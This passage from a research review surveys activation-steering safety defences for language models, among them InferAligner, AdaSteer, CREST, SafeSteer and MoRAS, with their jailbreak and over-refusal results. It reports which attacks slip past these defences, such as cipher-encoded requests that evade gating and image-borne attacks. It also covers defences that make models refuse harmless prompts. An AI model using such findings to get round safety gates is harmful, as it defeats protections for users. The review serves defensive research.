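Suppose a target model refuses 2% of harmless prompts without steering, 82% when steered with its own direction, and 42% when steered with a direction from another model. Its own direction raises the refusal rate by 80 percentage points and the other model's direction raises it by 40, so recovery is 40 / 80, or 50%.

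Recovery depended heavily on the prompts used to fit the map. A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions recovered 54% on average. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised recovery to 102%, slightly more than the target's own direction achieved. The regression did not need these prompts to be labelled as harmful or harmless. A map fitted only on grade-school maths problems recovered 2%, and random directions recovered at most 1%.

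In one example, Armstrong and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 70B with a direction from Qwen2.5 7B and asked it to name three jobs in computer programming. Llama listed the jobs as usual when the map between the two models was fitted on ordinary questions, but replied "I can't help with that information" when harmful and harmless prompts were added to the fitting data.

Model size and family mattered little once the map included such prompts. Recovery averaged 102% both within and across families, and a direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter version. Results were less dependable with small samples. Of 500 runs with the 32 added prompts, 97% recovered at least 80% of the effect, but the weakest recovered 44%.

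#### Why the fitting prompts matter

A regression can learn how two models correspond only along directions in which its data vary. If the prompts don't differ in harmfulness, it can't learn how to translate a harmfulness direction from one model to the other.

Armstrong and colleagues make this precise for ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ to keep the map's entries small. Along a principal direction in which the source activations vary by an amount s, the regression retains a fraction s / (s + λ) of the vector. With λ = 1, it keeps 99% where s = 99 and nothing where s = 0. They define a coverage score c as the length of the retained vector divided by its original length. If the two models correspond linearly on these prompts, the expected angle θ between the carried direction and the target's own satisfies:

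sin θ ≤ κ × √(1 − c²)

The number κ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. When coverage is full (c = 1), the right-hand side is zero and the two directions coincide.

The experiments broadly follow this prediction. The average coverage score for refusal was 0.46 with maths problems, 0.88 with ordinary questions and 0.995 when 256 prompts of each relevant kind were added. Runs that scored at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, compared with 4% for those below 0.8. Coverage is less useful for choosing a source model, because it did not predict which model pairs would do better with the same fitting prompts.

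#### Less favourable results

Armstrong and colleagues describe earlier work with more mixed results. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors between models of up to 3 billion parameters, both for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger). They fitted their maps on data from each task, which should help if the coverage account is right. Syed (2026) mapped a direction for misaligned behaviour across four model families. The mapped direction changed the target models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.

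Syed's result shows why random controls are necessary, since a change in behaviour alone does not prove that a map preserved a direction's meaning. In the refusal experiments, the near-zero controls rule out random disturbance as the cause of the change. Refusal may also be easier to test, because a random disturbance rarely produces a phrase such as "I can't help" but could easily disrupt a less specific behaviour. Poor coverage might also explain part of Syed's result, but Armstrong and colleagues did not test a misalignment direction.

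#### Targets that do not refuse

The map experiments leave out the kind of target Wang and colleagues designed InferAligner for. Armstrong and colleagues accepted a model as a refusal target only if it already refused at least half of harmful prompts and its own refusal direction raised refusal of harmless prompts by at least 30 percentage points. They needed something like the second condition because their measure, recovery, is meaningless when the target's own direction has almost no effect. They excluded Mistral 7B as a target because it refused only 9% of harmful prompts. They also tested four base models, but only with directions for correct answers and sentiment, because base models do not refuse reliably.

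Borrowing a refusal direction had little practical benefit for the target models that qualified. A direction computed in the target itself from the same 32 prompts recovered 97% of the full effect, compared with 103% for the borrowed one. The developer already has to run those prompts through the target to fit the map, so they only need to sort the prompts into harmful and harmless to compute the target's own direction.

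A more accurate map could be a disadvantage if the target does not refuse harmful requests. With good coverage, the carried direction approaches the target's own mean difference between harmful and harmless prompts. In InferAligner's experiments, that vector detected harm but did not make the model safer. A map fitted on such prompts would match the source's "harmful and about to refuse" to the target's "harmful and about to answer", so the carried direction could lose its push towards refusal. This is an inference from the mathematics, and Armstrong and colleagues did not test it. InferAligner avoids the problem between models built from the same base because it copies the aligned model's vector without fitting it to the target's behaviour.

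## Later papers that build on or respond to InferAligner

InferAligner copies a vector unchanged from one model to another, which limits it to closely related models. CREST, its closest successor, tries to remove that limit. Several other papers only cite or classify InferAligner, but *AdaSteer* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other defences on prompts that Wang and colleagues had not tried.

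### InferAligner as a baseline

Zhao and colleagues attacked three chat models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with seven kinds of jailbreak. They also measured how often the models fully answered prompts from XSTest and OKTest, two sets of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. InferAligner's evaluation did not include this check. A defence counted as successful only if GPT-4o classified the answer as an explicit refusal, so gibberish did not count as safe.

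Conditional activation steering (CAST), a rival defence that Lee and colleagues published in 2024, also uses a gate to decide when to steer. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, CAST compares a model's activations with stored condition vectors and steers only when they are similar enough. Users can combine conditions, for example to refuse legal and medical questions while answering everything else. CAST's resemblance to InferAligner doesn't prove that InferAligner influenced it, since Zou and colleagues had already made steering depend on the input in 2023.

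Each cell gives percentages for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, in that order.

| Defence | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 / 41.4 / 30.3 | 94.4 / 95.0 / 86.3 |
| InferAligner | 71.9 / 65.9 / 70.7 | 80.5 / 93.4 / 74.5 |
| CAST | 63.4 / 42.0 / 34.1 | 95.0 / 95.6 / 82.0 |
| AdaSteer | 91.9 / 91.7 / 85.9 | 97.9 / 91.1 / 92.8 |

InferAligner helped against jailbreaks, but much less than the near-total protection that Wang and colleagues reported. It also made Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 answer noticeably fewer harmless prompts, though the drop was small for Qwen2.5. The gate evidently turned on steering for some of these prompts, and the models then often refused.

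The weakest results came from disguised requests. InferAligner and CAST stopped none of the attacks written in cipher on Llama 3.1 or Qwen2.5. Jailbreak Antidote, which steers every input at a fixed strength, stopped 61% on Llama 3.1 and 72% on Qwen2.5. The gates in InferAligner and CAST probably didn't detect that the encoded requests were harmful. But the results on Gemma 2 don't fit this explanation, because InferAligner stopped 24% of the attacks on that model and Jailbreak Antidote stopped none.

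This comparison provides little evidence about the borrowed vector. Zhao and colleagues describe their InferAligner baseline as a projection and a threshold, mention no second model, and apply it to models that already had safety training. They tuned AdaSteer on four other jailbreak templates and tried several settings for two competing methods, but report no such search for InferAligner.

AdaSteer itself replaces the on/off gate with two adjustable pushes:

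new activation = old activation + λᵣ × r + λ꜀ × c

The vector r points towards refusal. It is the model's mean activation on harmful requests it refused minus its mean activation on harmful requests it answered. The vector c counteracts r on harmless prompts and is derived from the difference in activations between harmless and harmful requests that the model answered. The strengths of the two vectors, λᵣ and λ꜀, depend on the input. λᵣ is larger for prompts whose activations lie further from refusal, and λ꜀ is larger for prompts that look more harmless.

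When Zhao and colleagues removed the second push on Llama 3.1, the share of harmless prompts answered fell from 97.8% to 74.4%, while jailbreak defence hardly changed. Treating harmfulness and refusal as separate directions therefore helped the model answer more harmless prompts. Just 5 to 15 harmful requests that a model had answered were enough to compute the directions.

### Borrowing words instead of activations

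A developer can also make a target model safer by combining its next-token predictions with those of an aligned model. Nudging, by Fei, Razeghi and Singh, inserts the aligned model's predicted tokens wherever the target model is uncertain. Gan, Li and Luo (2026) introduced BlendIn in *To Intervene or Not*. BlendIn mixes the two models' probabilities and gives more weight to the model it estimates to be more reliable. Neither method requires the models' activations to match.

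In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), which introduces CREST, the same three researchers identified a flaw in this approach. A model trained for mathematics predicts an end marker once it has solved a problem, but a general chat model often assigns more probability to continuing, which can outweigh that prediction.

In their clearest example, Gan and colleagues used BlendIn to guide Mathstral 7B, a mathematics model, with the chat model Qwen3 8B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, fell from 79.0% to 27.7%. Of the wrong outputs, 84.8% contained the correct answer followed by more text. The scoring used the last value in each output, so it missed these answers, many of which a human reader would have found. Guidance from three other chat models left accuracy at about 76%, so the large drop was specific to the pairing with Qwen3 8B. They argue that nobody can predict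 such a pairing without testing it.

Both methods also intervene only when the target model is uncertain. A specialised model can write malware or recommend a dangerous drug with high confidence, and neither method would change that answer.

### CREST

CREST returns to steering activations. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that InferAligner avoids the problems of mixing probabilities, but object that it needs both models to have activations of the same length and corresponding layers. CREST instead fits a map between the two models.

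To set up the method, Gan and colleagues run 100 prompts, half safe and half unsafe, through the aligned model and choose the layer where the average activations for the two kinds are furthest apart, usually one of the last. They pair it with the layer at the same relative depth in the target model and use least squares to fit a map between the two layers' activations. A hundred prompts can't fully determine a map between activations with thousands of numbers each, so the choice of prompts matters, as it did for Armstrong and colleagues.

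CREST also detects danger differently. InferAligner's gate examines the prompt, whereas CREST lets the target model write the start of an answer, 15 tokens for code and mathematics and one for medicine. It then compares the activation of this partial answer with v, the target model's own mean difference between safe and unsafe partial answers:

threat score s = (1 − cos(activation, v)) / 2

The score runs from 0 to 1, and the threshold τ is the midpoint between the average scores for safe and unsafe examples. Below τ, CREST does nothing. From τ upwards, the strength is:

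α = α_max × σ(10 × (s − τ))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.4 and the maximum strength α_max is 1.2. A score of 0.3 leads to no steering, a score of 0.4 gives a strength of 0.6, and a score of 0.6 gives about 1.06. Steering therefore starts at half its maximum strength, so a harmless answer that scores just over the threshold is still steered substantially.

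The direction is new for every request. The aligned model processes the request with a safe instruction in front of it and, separately, the target model's partial answer. CREST subtracts the second activation from the first, scales the difference to length one and passes the result, d, through the map W:

new activation = old activation + α × ρ × Wd

The factor ρ is the average length of the target model's activations at that layer. Gan and colleagues include it so that the same α has roughly the same effect in different models. But the map can change the length of d, which may be why they chose an α_max of 1.2 for code and mathematics and only 0.02 for medicine.

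Steering lasts for 50 tokens, after which the target model continues alone. CREST could still suppress the end marker, because the target model computes the marker's probability from the activations that CREST changes, so Gan and colleagues' conclusion that it cannot is too strong. CREST does avoid mixing in another model's preference for longer answers.

The tests covered three specialised models. CREST used Llama 3.1 8B as its aligned model, while Nudging and BlendIn used aligned models from the target's own family. This favours Nudging and BlendIn because same-family pairs obscure fewer answers.

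| Target model | Measure | Unguided | Nudging | BlendIn | CREST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Insecure code (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Mathstral 7B | XSTest score (higher is better) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Refusal of unsafe medical questions (higher is better) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gains are modest. In code, the improvement is about 14 fewer insecure answers out of 351. In mathematics, CREST is barely ahead of Nudging. With Gemma 2 9B as the aligned model, CREST's XSTest score was 0.91, slightly below the unguided model's. Gan and colleagues do not report refusals of XSTest's safe prompts separately, so a higher score doesn't rule out more mistaken refusals.

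The scores also depended on how answers were prepared for the automated judge. Cutting off the first few tokens lowered CREST's medical score from 0.99 to 0.96, mostly because this removed the opening words of refusals. That drop is about as large as the differences between the methods.

The evidence on accuracy and speed is better. Turning on CREST's steering changed accuracy on coding, maths and medical tests by at most 0.01. CREST took 1.3 times as long as the unguided model, compared with 2.8 times for BlendIn and 7.0 times for Nudging. It is faster than both because it uses the aligned model at most twice per request.

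A gate is also useful because steering too often can make the model worse at programming. In one of their checks, fixing the threshold at 0.2 made steering switch on far more often. Insecure code fell further, to 0.10, but the share of programming problems solved dropped from about 0.23 to 0.05.

Gan and colleagues did not run InferAligner as a baseline. They could have done so for code, since the general Qwen2.5 7B chat model has the same architecture as the coding model. They left jailbreak tests to later work. All three target models already behaved safely on most of the test prompts, so their experiments, like Armstrong and colleagues', leave open whether a mapped vector can make a model without safety training refuse.

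### Other sources for the vector

SafetyLock, a 2024 method by Zhu, Yang and colleagues, also restores safety after fine-tuning. According to Gan and colleagues, it takes its directions from the same model before fine-tuning, when the model was still aligned. This needs no map, but the developer must have the earlier model. SafetyLock suits a chat model that lost some of its safety in fine-tuning, but it would not help with InferAligner's main targets, which had no safety training to restore.

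*SAFESTEER* (Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues, 2025) cites InferAligner in only one clause, but its method is similar. It also takes vectors from the chat version of Llama 2 7B and adds them to the base model. However, it computes a separate vector for each category of harm, such as violence or criminal planning, and describes no gate that switches steering off.

SafeSteer also has a different aim, which is to lead the model to a harmless answer on the same topic without an outright refusal. A character in a crime game, for example, might need to answer this way. SafeSteer's vector is the mean activation on safe text minus the mean on unsafe text, the reverse of InferAligner's subtraction.

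This reversal helps explain an apparent conflict between the two papers. Wang and colleagues could not make a model refuse by adding its own harmfulness vector. Ghosh and colleagues also took vectors from the 7B model itself, and in their best settings cut unsafe answers from 80% to zero in two of three categories. They were in effect subtracting harmfulness. Subtraction had also lowered ASR in Wang and colleagues' tests, though without producing clear refusals. The absence of refusals is a success by SafeSteer's standards, although the answers also became less coherent.

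The evidence that SafeSteer works with vectors taken from another model is harder to assess. Ghosh and colleagues report that vectors from the chat model improved the ordinary model's answers, but the table they cite labels its scores as results for the chat model.

*Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* lists InferAligner under "Multiple Model Methods" because it takes its steering vector from another model. The survey places CAST, which has a similar gate, among methods that use contrasting prompts in a single model. The most similar method in InferAligner's group is ConTrans, which converts concept vectors from a small aligned model to fit a larger unaligned one, including one from a different family. ConTrans therefore preceded CREST in using a fitted map to transfer alignment between model families.

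The survey also concludes that steering vectors "are transferable across models". InferAligner's experiments support this only for models built from the same base.

### Requests with images

Wang and colleagues did not test whether InferAligner's gate can distinguish dangerous pictures from harmless ones. In *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025), Park, Seo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 7B "How can I make the item in the image?" with pictures of harmless objects, such as chairs, and of weapons and explosives. The last-token activations for the two groups were hard to tell apart at every layer. InferAligner's gate relies on the same kind of activation, so it might also fail to distinguish them, although Park and colleagues did not test it.

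Adding a short description of the picture to the prompt separated the groups better. Their method, MoRAS, uses this longer prompt to estimate risk by comparing the model's first three predicted tokens with those of typical refusals. It then returns to the original prompt and steers the first three tokens of the answer:

new activation = old activation + risk × (average refusal activation − old activation)

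The activation stays the same at a risk of 0 and becomes the refusal average at a risk of 1. On FigStep, a set of attacks that hide harmful text in images, the attack success rate fell from 59.3% to 2.8%, while scores on ordinary visual tasks stayed the same. Park and colleagues build on Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction and do not discuss InferAligner, so MoRAS looks like a parallel development.

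*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024) names InferAligner as one of several methods that look for differences between harmful and harmless inputs. It argues instead that models give unsafe answers about pictures because adding an image shifts the activations away from those the language model has for plain text, which weakens its safety training. The proposed remedy, CMRM, reverses this shift so that the existing safety training works again.

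### Side effects on safety

Steering a model for an unrelated purpose can make it more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that jailbreaks succeeded more often under steering, while scores on general knowledge tests typically changed by less than 5%. The main evidence that InferAligner does no damage is stable task accuracy, which would not reveal this kind of problem.

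The damage to safety may be avoidable. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) traces it to a single direction within the steering vector that contributes little to the intended effect. Removing that direction largely restored safety, including against types of attack that were not used to find it, with little increase in mistaken refusals.
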